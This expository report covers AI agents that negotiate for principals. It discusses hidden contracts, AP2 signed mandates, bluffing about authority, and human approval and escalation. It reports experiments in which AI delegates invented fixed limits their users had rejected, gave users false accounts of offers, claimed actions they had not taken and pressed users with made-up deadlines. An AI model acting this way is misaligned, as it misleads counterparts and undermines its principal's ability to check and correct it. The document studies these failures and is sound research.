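In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract can work as a commitment if the other side cannot see it. Katz assumed that some contract would make the delegate act just as the principal wants, that everyone knows this, and that principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, delegation does not change the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, which are those reached when no player could gain by changing only their own plan.

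The counterpart cannot respond to a limit it cannot see. A secret floor of 84 does not raise the buyer's offer, so the seller does best with a delegate that accepts anything above 60. The buyer can work this out and bargains as if facing the seller in person. Katz also found exceptions when the conditions fail, for example when the delegate's preferences differ from the principal's. An AI delegate has no income to protect and no effort to avoid, so apart from its errors, it meets Katz's conditions at least as well as a human does.

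A hidden contract can still matter if the counterpart guesses that it is tough. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who decides in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. But the responder can instead hire a delegate. A tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, while a weak contract pays for accepting either offer.

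The proposer sees that there is a delegate but not which contract it has. Let *p* be the probability that the contract is tough. A low offer then brings the proposer 5(1 − *p*) on average, and a high offer brings 1. The proposer makes the high offer if

5(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, so *p* ≥ 4/5.

The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the proposer expects a tough contract and offers $5. In the other, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume the contract was weak and offer $1 anyway. Koçkesen and Ok consider the tough equilibrium more plausible because hiring a delegate costs money, and it would be odd for the responder to pay for one just to get the $1 available without a delegate.

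This argument is weaker for AI delegates. They cost little and people use them mainly to save time, so a buyer who meets one learns almost nothing about its instructions. The buyer may learn more from which model the delegate runs on, since Liang and Xu found that models differed greatly in how much of the profit they captured.

### When the principal can change the contract

Koçkesen and Ok assumed that nobody changes the contract after the game begins. Suppose instead that the contract can be changed, and that the proposer offers $1 to a delegate with a tough contract. Refusing would leave the responder with nothing, so the responder and the delegate can both do better by replacing the contract, accepting the dollar and sharing it. The proposer foresees this and offers $1. Gerratana and Koçkesen explain that a contract that can be changed freely has no strategic effect, even if the other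 side can see it.

A written promise not to change the contract may not help. In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*, a New York case from 1919, Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the parties can change a clause that forbids changes, like any other clause.

In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics (2001) studied a seller who can bargain with a buyer in person or through an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate the contract with the seller, but this takes time. Bester and Sákovics found that the cost of this delay preserves part of the commitment effect, and that delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough.

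The result depends on the wait being costly. In the bicycle sale, suppose the buyer can get the price down to 80 by waiting for the seller to lower the floor, but the wait costs the buyer 3. Waiting then costs the buyer 83 in total, so a floor of 82 holds but a floor of 84 does not. If the seller answers messages within a minute, the wait costs almost nothing, so the floor barely raises the price. A company whose pricing committee meets once a month is in a stronger position, provided the buyer knows about the schedule and needs the goods sooner.

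Gerratana and Koçkesen point out that renegotiation can also fail because the person who must agree to the change may not know what the counterpart has offered. A seller may learn that an item was sold without learning the price. If the delegate then asks for a lower floor, the seller cannot tell whether the buyer is standing firm or the delegate wants an easy sale. The seller may refuse, and a buyer who expects this has reason to take the floor seriously. The commitment holds in their bargaining example but not in another game they examine, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. AI delegates usually remove this obstacle because they can forward the entire conversation to the principal.

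### Why a delegate's word carries little weight

An ordinary AI delegate meets none of the three conditions. The buyer cannot read its instructions, cannot check what it says about them, and knows that the seller can replace them in seconds. The delegate can write "I am not authorised to go lower" as easily when it is false as when it is true.

Outside institutions could help the other side see and believe a delegate's limit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish environments where several organisations run agents under agreed rules from open ones with no central authority. In a marketplace with agreed rules, the operator could store each delegate's mandate, show the other side any limit the principal chose to disclose, and block changes until the talks ended. On the open internet, two strangers' delegates have no such operator.

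Special hardware could also help the other side believe a limit. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. A seller's delegate could use one to prove that its program has a floor of 84 and accepts no new instructions before Friday. The paper cites measurements showing that this protection slows AI chips by no more than 7%. However, researchers have found ways to extract secrets from sealed areas, for instance by timing their operations.

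However, this proof covers only one delegate. The seller could start another delegate with a floor of 60, or write to the buyer personally. The limit would bind the seller only if somebody also blocked every other way of selling, which a marketplace could do if it controlled the listing.

### How a signed mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. AP2 uses digital signatures to let a user's agent prove that it has authority to buy something. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

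AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two kinds of signed mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. Each starts as an open mandate, which sets conditions, and ends as a closed mandate for a specific purchase.

Suppose a user wants a certain pair of sneakers for at most $200 and does not plan to be there when the agent buys them:

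1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate listing the acceptable shoes and shops, and an open Payment Mandate with the price range.
2. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows both drafts to the user. The user confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the merchant signs a checkout that states the items and the total.
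4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Each includes a code calculated from the merchant's checkout, which ties it to that purchase.
5. The user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, checks the Payment Mandates against the price range and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandates against the permitted items and shops, then starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor makes its own checks, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

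The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In a sample from AP2's documentation, the mandate for a pair of $199 sneakers lasts one hour.

If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly, which amounts to ratification. If the user is absent, the merchant or the credential provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase. The documentation suggests that merchants do this when they are unsure what the user wants.

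### What the signature proves

The signatures prove that the user approved certain conditions, that the agent that used the mandates is the one named in them, and that the merchant offered this checkout. In some set-ups the agent's provider signs for the user, so the merchant has to trust the provider. If a dispute arises, the mandates and receipts give everyone the same evidence.

Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. It also does not prove how much the user is willing to pay. A user who signs a mandate for $85 in the morning can sign one for $95 in the afternoon, or sign both at once and let the agent show only the lower one.

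AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one. This stops the agent from buying the same thing twice, but the agent can still return with a higher limit after a rejection. AP2's constraints restrict the agent's purchases by factors such as shop, item, amount, date and repetition, but they don't restrict what the user may sign next.

The price range would come too late to influence the price in any case, because the merchant names the total before the agent presents its mandates. The Payment Mandate, which contains the price range, goes to the payment companies, and the mandate the merchant receives lists only the permitted shops and items. This protects a buyer who wants to hide a ceiling, but doesn't help one who wants to use it as leverage. The protection is weaker if the merchant processes its own payments, which AP2 allows,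 because it could then see the price range and record it for the customer's next purchase.

### Which limit to disclose

Suppose the bicycle buyer would pay up to 100, the seller does not know this, and the price will be 80 if the buyer discloses nothing. If the buyer proves a ceiling before the bargaining starts, the effect depends on whether the seller demands the whole ceiling or splits the difference between 60 and the ceiling.

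| What the buyer proves | Price if the seller demands the ceiling | Price if the seller splits the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 |
| A ceiling of 100 | 100 | 80 |
| A binding ceiling of 85 | 85 | 72.5 |
| A binding ceiling of 75 | 75 | 67.5 |

In this example, proving to the seller that the buyer's ceiling is 100 cannot lower the price and may raise it by 20, because the proof reveals the buyer's reservation value. The same disclosure eliminated the delegate's gain in Liu's experiment.

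Compared with staying silent, proving a ceiling of 85 saves the buyer 7.5 if the seller splits the difference, but costs the buyer 5 if the seller demands the full 85. Proving that ceiling would also help against a tougher seller who would otherwise have got 90. To be sure of a lower price, the buyer has to prove a ceiling below the price it expects to pay anyway. A ceiling of 75 does this with either kind of seller, but it rules out a deal with a seller whose reservation value is 78.

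These savings require the ceiling to be binding. If the seller thinks the buyer can sign a new mandate, a signed ceiling of 85 works more like an opening bid. It shows that the buyer is ready to pay 85, so the seller can ask for 90.

Making facts easy to prove can also put pressure on people who would rather say nothing. Schlegel and Sun mention a classic result in economics that people who can prove a fact about themselves may have to disclose it even when it is unfavourable. If buyers could prove their reservation values, those with low values would do so, and sellers would assume that the silent ones could pay more. Signed ceilings create less of this pressure because anyone can sign a low one, so a ceiling of 85 doesn't prove how much the bicycle is worth to the buyer.

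### Proving only part of a mandate

AP2 already lets an agent reveal only parts of a mandate. If a user has approved five shops, the agent can show one of them that it is on the list without naming the other four. Wagman wants mandates to also cover the user's priorities and acceptable trade-offs, and wants others to be able to check the relevant ones without seeing the user's private instructions.

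A price limit could stay partly hidden too. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden number is above or below some figure without revealing the number. A proof that the buyer's ceiling is at least 80 assures the seller that a deal at 80 is within the delegate's authority, but it also encourages the seller to ask for more. A proof that the ceiling is at most 85 gives the buyer leverage if the seller expects the ceiling to last.

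A seller who can demand that a delegate prove its authority for any price can soon work out the ceiling. If the ceiling is a whole number from 60 to 100, six yes-or-no answers are always enough to find it, because each answer can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. A delegate should therefore prove its authority only for a price that both sides have already agreed on.

Hiding parts of the mandate also makes it harder to gain leverage. A seller who sees a ceiling of 85 and a block of hidden text may suspect that the hidden text lets the delegate ask the buyer to approve prices up to 95. To make the ceiling believable, the buyer has to reveal enough of the mandate to rule out such exceptions. A buyer who only wants to show that the delegate may pay 80 can hide nearly everything else.

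Schlegel and Sun suggest another possibility, in which the two sides share their valuations inside sealed hardware that provably deletes them afterwards. Neither side could then use the other's valuation in later negotiations. But the hardware cannot check whether the valuations are true. A buyer who would pay 100 has reason to enter 85, and a seller who would accept 60 has reason to enter 90. If both do so, the hardware finds no price acceptable to both.

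### Whether a delegate should bluff about its authority

A delegate can keep a limit secret without lying by declining to discuss its instructions, or by saying that its price is 90 without saying whether it could accept less. It bluffs about its authority if it says that it may not go below 90 when its floor is 60. AI agents sometimes present soft preferences as fixed, and experiments have measured how often.

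A seller can benefit from bluffing because a buyer who believes the claim pays 90 instead of 80, while the seller remains free to accept less. Human negotiators also exaggerate their constraints, as Putnam expected governments to do, so a seller whose delegate never bluffs may be at a disadvantage.

But the claim works only while enough of the sellers who make it are honest. Let *h* be the share of these sellers who really cannot go below 90, and suppose a refusal ends the talks. A buyer who pays 90 gains 10. A buyer who insists on 80 gains 20 if the claim is a bluff and nothing if it is true, which averages 20(1 − *h*). The buyer does better to insist if

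20(1 − *h*) > 10, so *h* < 1/2.

Suppose one seller in five really has a floor of 90. If the other four all claim to have one, *h* is only 20%, and buyers insist on 80. The four bluffers then sell at 80, as they would have without bluffing. The honest seller loses a deal at 90 that the buyer would have been glad to make. Bluffing can get a seller a higher price while it is rare, and a bluffer loses nothing here if it fails, so every flexible seller has a reason to try it until buyers stop believing anyone.

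AI delegates may reach that point faster than people do. Copies of one popular model can conduct thousands of negotiations a day, and regular counterparts will notice how often its "final" limits move. Stored instructions and messages can also expose a bluff afterwards, which matters to a company that wants to keep the customer. Even a successful bluff can lose the seller a gain of up to 22, if a buyer who can pay no more than 82 believes the claim and leaves.

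Most principals therefore lose little from a ban on false claims of authority, since buyers have good reason to discount claims they cannot check. The ban could also make true claims more useful, because buyers who knew that a delegate never lied about its mandate could trust that the floor it stated was real.

The seller could then give such a delegate a floor of 84 without telling it the reservation value of 60. The delegate could truthfully say it may not accept less than 84, and it could not leak a figure it did not have. But the buyer could still ask it to check with the seller, so the floor would raise the price only if the buyer expected the seller to refuse or take too long to answer.

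## Human approval in experiments with AI negotiators

Models of ratification usually give the approver only a yes-or-no vote, but the owner of an AI agent can also brief the agent and answer its questions during the talks before approving the deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, by Jane Pan, You Lyu and colleagues, describes PRESENT, an experiment designed to measure what this involvement changes.

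In each run, two agents built on the same language model negotiate with each other. In half of the runs, one of them has a user, the study's word for a principal. The user is also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so no people took part. The user has three tasks:

1. Before the talks, the user briefs the agent, which may ask questions.
2. During the talks, the agent may consult the user privately. The user doesn't see the messages between the two agents.
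3. When the agent wants to accept an offer, the user must consent. If the user refuses, the talks continue.

In the other half of the runs, neither agent has a user. Each agent's written instructions state its side's costs and preferences, and the agent closes deals alone, as the agents in Project Deal did. Eight models each played all seven games 100 times under each condition, for a total of 11,200 runs.

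### Results by game

Having a user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average, but the gain varied greatly between games.

| Game | What the agents negotiate | Average change in payout | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of one item | +35.8% | +24.9% to +43.8% |
| Ultimatum | The division of $100 | +25.9% | +17.0% to +32.6% |
| Service Contract | An engineer's hourly rate and contract length | +19.2% | −22.9% to +37.9% |
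| Bike Sale | The price of a used bicycle | +12.4% | −0.6% to +20.1% |
| Car Sale | The price of a used car | +1.4% | −2.8% to +11.7% |
| CaSiNo | The division of food, water and firewood | +1.0% | −5.3% to +5.2% |
| Deal or No Deal | The division of books, hats and balls | −0.7% | −5.2% to +4.4% |

The changes in the last two games are too small to distinguish from zero. In both games, the two sides value the items differently and do not know each other's values. The agents have to find trades that suit both sides as well as be tough.

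The percentages are hard to compare between games because payouts are calculated differently in each. Pan and colleagues divide each change by the highest average payout either side reached. For the bicycle, a seller's payout is the price minus 650, and a buyer's is 750 minus the price. If the agents always make a deal and would otherwise agree on $700, a gain of 12.4% moves the price by about $7. For the car, the seller's payout is the entire price. At a price of around $13,000, a gain of 1.4% is about $180.

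The car seller's stated minimum is $12,000, and the buyer's payout falls to zero at $15,000. The $180 is about 6% of the range between them, and the $7 is 7% of the bicycle's range. By this rough estimate, users helped about equally in the two sales. The car's scoring has another flaw for a study of delegation, because it treats a sale at $11,000 as better than no sale even though the seller has ruled out that price.

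Pan and colleagues do not report how many negotiations ended in agreement. Failed talks count in the averages as zero, except in CaSiNo, where each side gets 5 points. An average gain of 40 on the bicycle could therefore come from 40 in every run, or from 50 in four runs out of five and no deal in the fifth. The omission matters most in the Service Contract game, where the engineer won't accept less than $100 an hour and the manager won't pay more than $105, so the agents can easily fail to find a rate both accept. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did 22.9% worse in this game with a user. It may have lost more deals or settled for worse rates, but it isn't possible to tell which from the published figures.

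Only one side had a user in these runs. If both sides had active users, much of the gain could cancel out.

### What the active user contributed

The agents without a user already knew their side's costs and preferences, so the user must have contributed something else. To find out what, Pan and colleagues ran two more versions with less active users. The opening-only user briefed the agent normally, then answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" and consented to every deal. The passive user did the same, except that its briefing contained only the private information and no advice.

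| User's involvement | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled its user |
|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Active in the briefing only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% |

A passive user produced no gain, and a good briefing produced roughly half of the gain, so it seems to come from what the user tells the agent. In the published CaSiNo transcript, the user tells the agent to open by asking for all the firewood and two of the three packages of food, and to give up water first. An agent that knew the user's values could have worked out this bargaining advice alone, but agents without a user apparently did so less often or less well.

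Another test supports this reading. An agent with a user normally has to ask for the user's costs and preferences. When Pan and colleagues gave some of these agents the information directly, the gain hardly changed.

The adviser need not be more capable than the agent. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% from a user that ran on the same model. But the choice of adviser matters. In the Ultimatum game, three agent models gained an average of 24.9% with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user and only 10.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. In the bicycle sale, the gain was larger with Claude Sonnet 5 (19.8%) than with GPT-5.6 Terra (14.8%). Real people could give better or worse advice than either model, and they would take longer to give it.

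If advice produces the gain, a principal might get much of that gain by writing the same advice into the mandate once. The experiment did not test this. A test would require copying the user's opening advice into the instructions of an agent that has no user.

### Whether consent raised the payout

Because the passive user never refused, the result for this user shows only that approval adds nothing when it is a formality, and leaves open whether the power to refuse has any value.

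A more direct test kept the active user but removed the consent step, so the agent could close the deal itself. With four of the eight models, the gain was 22.5% without the consent step and 24.0% with it. The 1.5-point difference is about as large as the margin of error. Both gains exceed the main result because this test used only some of the seven games. Over all seven, the same four models gained an average of 12.7%.

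Consent thus added little when the user had already advised the agent. But under this design, consent was also unlikely to work as a bargaining constraint. The published instructions for the other agent do not mention that a user must approve the deal, so that agent had no reason to offer more from the start. The users' instructions state that missing a target is not a sufficient reason to refuse. These users therefore resembled an owner who gains by approving any price above their reservation value, rather than a board that rejects everything under 84.

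To isolate the effect of approval, an experiment would have to give every agent the same advice and then vary two things at random. One is whether the deal needs the consent of an approver who refuses any price under 84. The other is whether the counterpart learns of this before making an offer. For a seller with a reservation value of 60, the comparisons would show the following:

- If the price rises only when the counterpart knows about the approver, the requirement works as leverage.
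- If it rises even when the counterpart doesn't know, the gain comes from refusing deals and asking for more.
- If the price rises but fewer talks end in a sale, the seller's average gain shows whether the higher price was worth the lost deals.

Another group whose approver accepts anything above 60 would show whether the counterpart concedes to an approver who has no reason to refuse. The experiment would also have to record the counterpart's payout, since a higher price for the seller could come with a smaller joint gain.

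### Firmer bargaining and invented limits

Agents with a user bargained harder. They averaged 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and conceded less at each step in six of the seven games. They also opened with more ambitious offers on average, though not in every game.

The agents also claimed limits that did not exist. Pan and colleagues use the term "preference hardening" for cases where an agent presents a user's preference as a fixed requirement, or as something the agent has no authority to change. This happened in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one. In one run, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable."

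Inventing a limit is the tactic Schelling described, but without a real commitment behind it, and it had almost no connection with the payout. The correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.39 for ambitious opening offers. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in payouts associated with each tactic, which is less than 1% for invented limits and about 15% for opening offers.

A correlation this weak is what one would expect if the other agent ignored claims it could not check. But the correlation could also hide a benefit of invented limits, if agents use them mostly in talks that are already going badly.

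Agents with a user also made more factual errors and empty threats. An agent misstated the offers to the other side, pressed it with invented urgency or brought up terms outside the negotiation in 5.5% of runs with a user, compared with 2.6% without one. In one case, an agent warned that both sides would soon end up with nothing, although 30 of the 40 turns remained. Longer talks, which leave more room for such behaviour, explained only about a third of the increase.

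### What the approver knows

A principal who approves a deal relies on the agent's account of it. In PRESENT, agents gave their users a false or seriously incomplete account of the offers in 13.0% of runs. In 3.3% they claimed to have done something they had not done, and in 2.5% they pressured the user with invented urgency. One agent announced that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no such time limit.

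Misreporting rates varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported in 46.0% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 15.1% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.3%. Pan and colleagues did not test the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI as agents. They used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to detect the errors, after checking its judgements against one researcher's on 20 runs. The two agreed well but not perfectly, so small differences between models may not be real.

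Two of the published cases show what an approver can and cannot catch. In the first, the other side offered a user two hats, but the agent reported the offer as two hats and a ball, and the user told it to accept. When the agent then asked for the user's consent, the experiment's software attached the exact terms to the request. The agent blamed the system for the discrepancy, but the user saw that the ball was missing and refused.

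The second case is the $43 deal that the user had allowed only if the other side refused $42. The agent promised to offer $42 first, then accepted $43 without doing so. When it asked for the user's consent, it said the other side had "held firm at $43." The attached terms were correct, so the user had no way to notice that the agent had never offered $42.

An approver therefore needs to know more than the terms. Suppose a bicycle seller with a reservation value of 60 has an offer of 70, and there is a 60% chance that the buyer would pay 80 if asked. Suppose also that the buyer would keep the offer of 70 open. Asking for 80 is then worth

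0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16,

compared with 10 for accepting at once. If the delegate falsely reports that the buyer has already refused 80, the seller accepts 70 and loses 6 on average. The approval screen would show the right price, and the seller would think the approval had worked.

Ordinary software could supply much of the missing information. It could attach the full list of offers from both sides, mark any instruction the delegate did not carry out, and show whether the other side really set a deadline. In the first case above, a plain record of the terms was enough to stop the wrong deal.

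Letting users read the messages between agents may not be enough to make the agents more accurate. When Pan and colleagues gave users access to all of these messages, the agents misled users in 13.9% of runs, compared with 13.4% in matching runs without access. Payouts did not improve either. However, the rate measures what the agents wrote, not how often users believed it, so access could still have protected some users from being fooled.

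When Pan and colleagues removed the consent step, the rate at which agents misled their users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%. An agent that does not have to describe a deal has fewer chances to describe it wrongly, so the drop is not a good reason to abolish approval.

Misreporting had almost no correlation with the payout, so a high payout doesn't mean that an agent's reports are reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported most often and also gained the most from having a user. A company that judges its delegates only by the prices they get could easily miss the misreporting.

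### People who want to keep control

Simulated users cannot show how much control real people want or how they use it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. The players' private values for the colours differed, so trades could benefit both sides. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

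Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The coach commented on a move the player had already planned.
- The delegate chose and made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could decline the AI's help on any turn. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. One player who liked the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

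Yet groups did best when they had access to the delegate. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved about 54% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate added an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

The evidence for the delegate's advantage is suggestive but weak. The result is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. The comparison group also played at a different time. Chance may have inflated the estimate for delegate groups. At about 62%, it is above the 60% that all-AI groups reached in simulations, even though people with a delegate still made about half of their proposals themselves.

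Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter." People tended to propose small, even swaps, while the AI proposed larger trades that created more value. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30% of players with the coach changed their proposal after its comments.

Going by the paper's figures, this filter seems to be only a small part of the explanation. Proposals made with the adviser's help created an average joint gain of 3.20 per completed trade, almost as much as the delegate's 3.29. The larger difference was in the proposals people made without help, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. If the unaided proposals in adviser games had matched those in delegate games, more than four fifths of the gap per trade would have disappeared.

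Zhu and colleagues consider two possibilities. Players may have learned from the delegate's bolder offers, or better bargainers may have been more likely to play unaided when the alternative was a delegate they could not control. Time pressure may also have made the adviser less helpful, because the model took about 11 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its suggestion.

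The experiment measured how much the groups gained together, so it does not show whether a veto helps one side get a better price. The players did not know whether the others were using AI, so no player's veto could serve as a limit that the others knew about. The experiment does show that people value control for its own sake, or at least do not choose the form of help that brings the largest gains. The players had not learned how well the AI performed, so some may have been cautious about an unfamiliar system.

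Zhu and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a compromise they call a veto window. The delegate's decision takes effect automatically unless the user objects within a set time. For example, a bicycle seller's delegate might agree to 80 at noon, and the sale would become final at one o'clock unless the seller objected. The buyer waits less than under ordinary ratification, and the deal is more likely to stand because silence counts as consent. But a seller who feels obliged to check every deal saves no time, and one who never checks has in effect given the delegate full authority.

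### ChatGPT Wallet and approval of every purchase

OpenAI chose full control for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on November 13, 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States. The wallet lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, buy things online. An agent can find the goods and prepare the purchase. The user then reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agent pays with a token and, according to OpenAI, never has access to the card details.

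Ratification here serves only to protect the user from an agent that picks the wrong item or misstates the cost. The protection depends on what the user sees. In Wagman's example of the failed family holiday, a user who saw the flight dates before paying would probably notice the wrong weekend. They would notice the missing checked bags only if the screen showed whether they were included, and they could not tell from a hotel's name and price that the beach is 40 minutes away.

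Wagman argues that approval of every purchase "will not last, and it shouldn't," and expects mandates set in advance to replace it. People who approve many payments may stop reading what they approve.

The PRESENT results give some support to the case for mandates. A good briefing produced about half of the gain from an active user, and removing the consent step did little or no harm to results. Time spent on instructions may therefore help more than time spent on a final click. But that final step protected the user who refused the two hats without the ball. No instruction given in advance would have helped, because the agent had misread the offer and did not detect the mistake until after the user had told it to accept.

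A shop or wallet provider could keep the benefit of that check without asking a person to approve everything. Software could compare the exact terms with both the mandate and the agent's description of the deal, and involve the user only if it finds a difference. This would have caught the missing ball, but it would not catch a hotel in the wrong place unless the user had mentioned the beach.

The user's approval also would not reveal that the agent had left out a better option. OpenAI takes no share of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that a platform that later earns money from merchants would have a conflict of interest its users could not see. An agent might then present one hotel at $200 a night and omit an equally good one at $150. The user would see accurate terms, approve them and pay $50 a night more than necessary.

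## When the delegate must go back to its principal

A check that involves the principal only when something looks wrong is a form of escalation, so the principal has to decide beforehand which cases the delegate should refer back.

### Triggers and powers

An escalation rule needs a trigger, which tells the delegate when to stop and ask. A bicycle seller might use any of these:

| Trigger | The seller's instruction | Problem it addresses |
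|---|---|---|
| Price threshold | "Ask about any offer between 60 and 75." | A floor that would block an acceptable sale |
| New issue | "Ask if the buyer raises anything except price and payment date." | Promises that nobody thought to forbid |
| Irreversible term | "Ask before you agree to ship without payment." | Mistakes that the seller cannot undo |
| Low confidence | "Ask unless you are 98% sure the terms meet my limits." | Misread offers or instructions |
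| Impasse | "Ask after three rounds in which neither side moves." | Deadlock |

In GAIA, Zhao and Li's design for business negotiations, the delegate also goes back to its principal after two or three rounds without new information, or when it suspects manipulation. One of their examples is a counterpart that demands a client list before continuing.

The rule must also settle what the principal may do in response:

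- **Approve** the offer, which settles this one case.
- **Refuse** it and send the delegate back under the old limits.
- **Widen the mandate**, for instance by lowering the floor from 75 to 68, so that the delegate need not ask again about 70.
- **Take over** and negotiate in person. The delegate can then no longer decline an offer by pointing to its limited authority.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, offers two ways for an agent to check with a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In the simpler one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, control returns to a person, who can change the details or add information before the agent acts.

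A principal who is asleep may not respond, so the rule needs a default. Refusing is the safer default for an irreversible term, but a seller with a reservation value of 60 might prefer the delegate to accept an offer of 74 that expires in an hour.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the delegate's decision is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of a review, including delay. If the principal always catches the mistake, referral pays when

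*pL* > *c*, so *p* > *c*/*L*.

If a wrong decision would lose $2,000 and a review costs $40, the delegate should refer any decision with more than a 2% chance of being wrong to its principal. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when language models hand decisions back to people, expresses the same rule as a confidence threshold of 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from a wrong decision. In this example, the threshold is 98%.

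Delay can add a lot to *c*. If the buyer has a 3% chance of leaving during the wait, and the deal would bring a $1,000 profit, the wait costs another $30 on average. The threshold rises to 70/2,000, or 3.5%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore raises the threshold by the chance that an error remains after review. If that chance is 3%, a $40 review is worth the cost only when the delegate's chance of error is above 5%.

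*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a single threshold for deferring cannot minimise costs when one kind of error is more expensive than another. If asking the principal costs $40, wrongly accepting an offer loses $2,000, and wrongly refusing one loses $400, the delegate should ask before accepting when the chance of error is above 2%, and before refusing when it is above 10%.

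### One person and twenty negotiations

Zhao and Li imagine a manufacturer's purchasing team with 20 supplier negotiations under way at once. Suppose that one person supervises all of them, that each produces one referral per eight-hour day, and that a review takes 20 minutes on average. The reviews take 400 of the 480 minutes available, so there seems to be time to spare. But referrals arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before a review starts is

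20 × (400/480) / (1 − 400/480) = 100 minutes.

If the delegates refer half as many cases, the wait falls to about 14 minutes.

Each review therefore also delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of people who check AI drafts, includes this delay and finds that the risk of error must be higher to justify a review when the reviewer is busier. If a $40 review also costs the other negotiations $60 in delay, the risk needed to justify it rises from 2% to 5%.

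When there isn't time for every worthwhile review, the supervisor should start with the cases where review saves the most, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves for a fixed number of reviews. These may not be the cases most likely to be wrong. A 30% chance of losing $200 costs $60 on average, so a $40 review saves $20. A 4% chance of losing $5,000 costs $200 on average, so the same $40 review saves $160. In practice, the supervisor must also guess which cases will arrive later in the day.

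### How people respond to repeated requests

The calculation so far assumes that the twentieth review of the day is as careful as the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask permission for many of its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers complete a coding session in which it replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check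 blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because the projects were not their own. Even if people do several times better with their own money, the cost rule changes a lot. If a reviewer catches only a share *d* of mistakes, a referral is worth its cost when *p* > *c*/(*dL*). With a $2,000 loss and a $40 review, the threshold is 2% for a perfect reviewer, about 15% for one who catches 13.6% of mistakes, and 40% for one who catches 5%. A tired reviewer who clicks "approve" without checking spends far less than $40 worth of time but provides almost no protection.

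More referrals can make the outcome worse if the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 cases perfectly, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. The cases were 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately difficult. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation shows how the problem could arise but not how many referrals a real person can handle.

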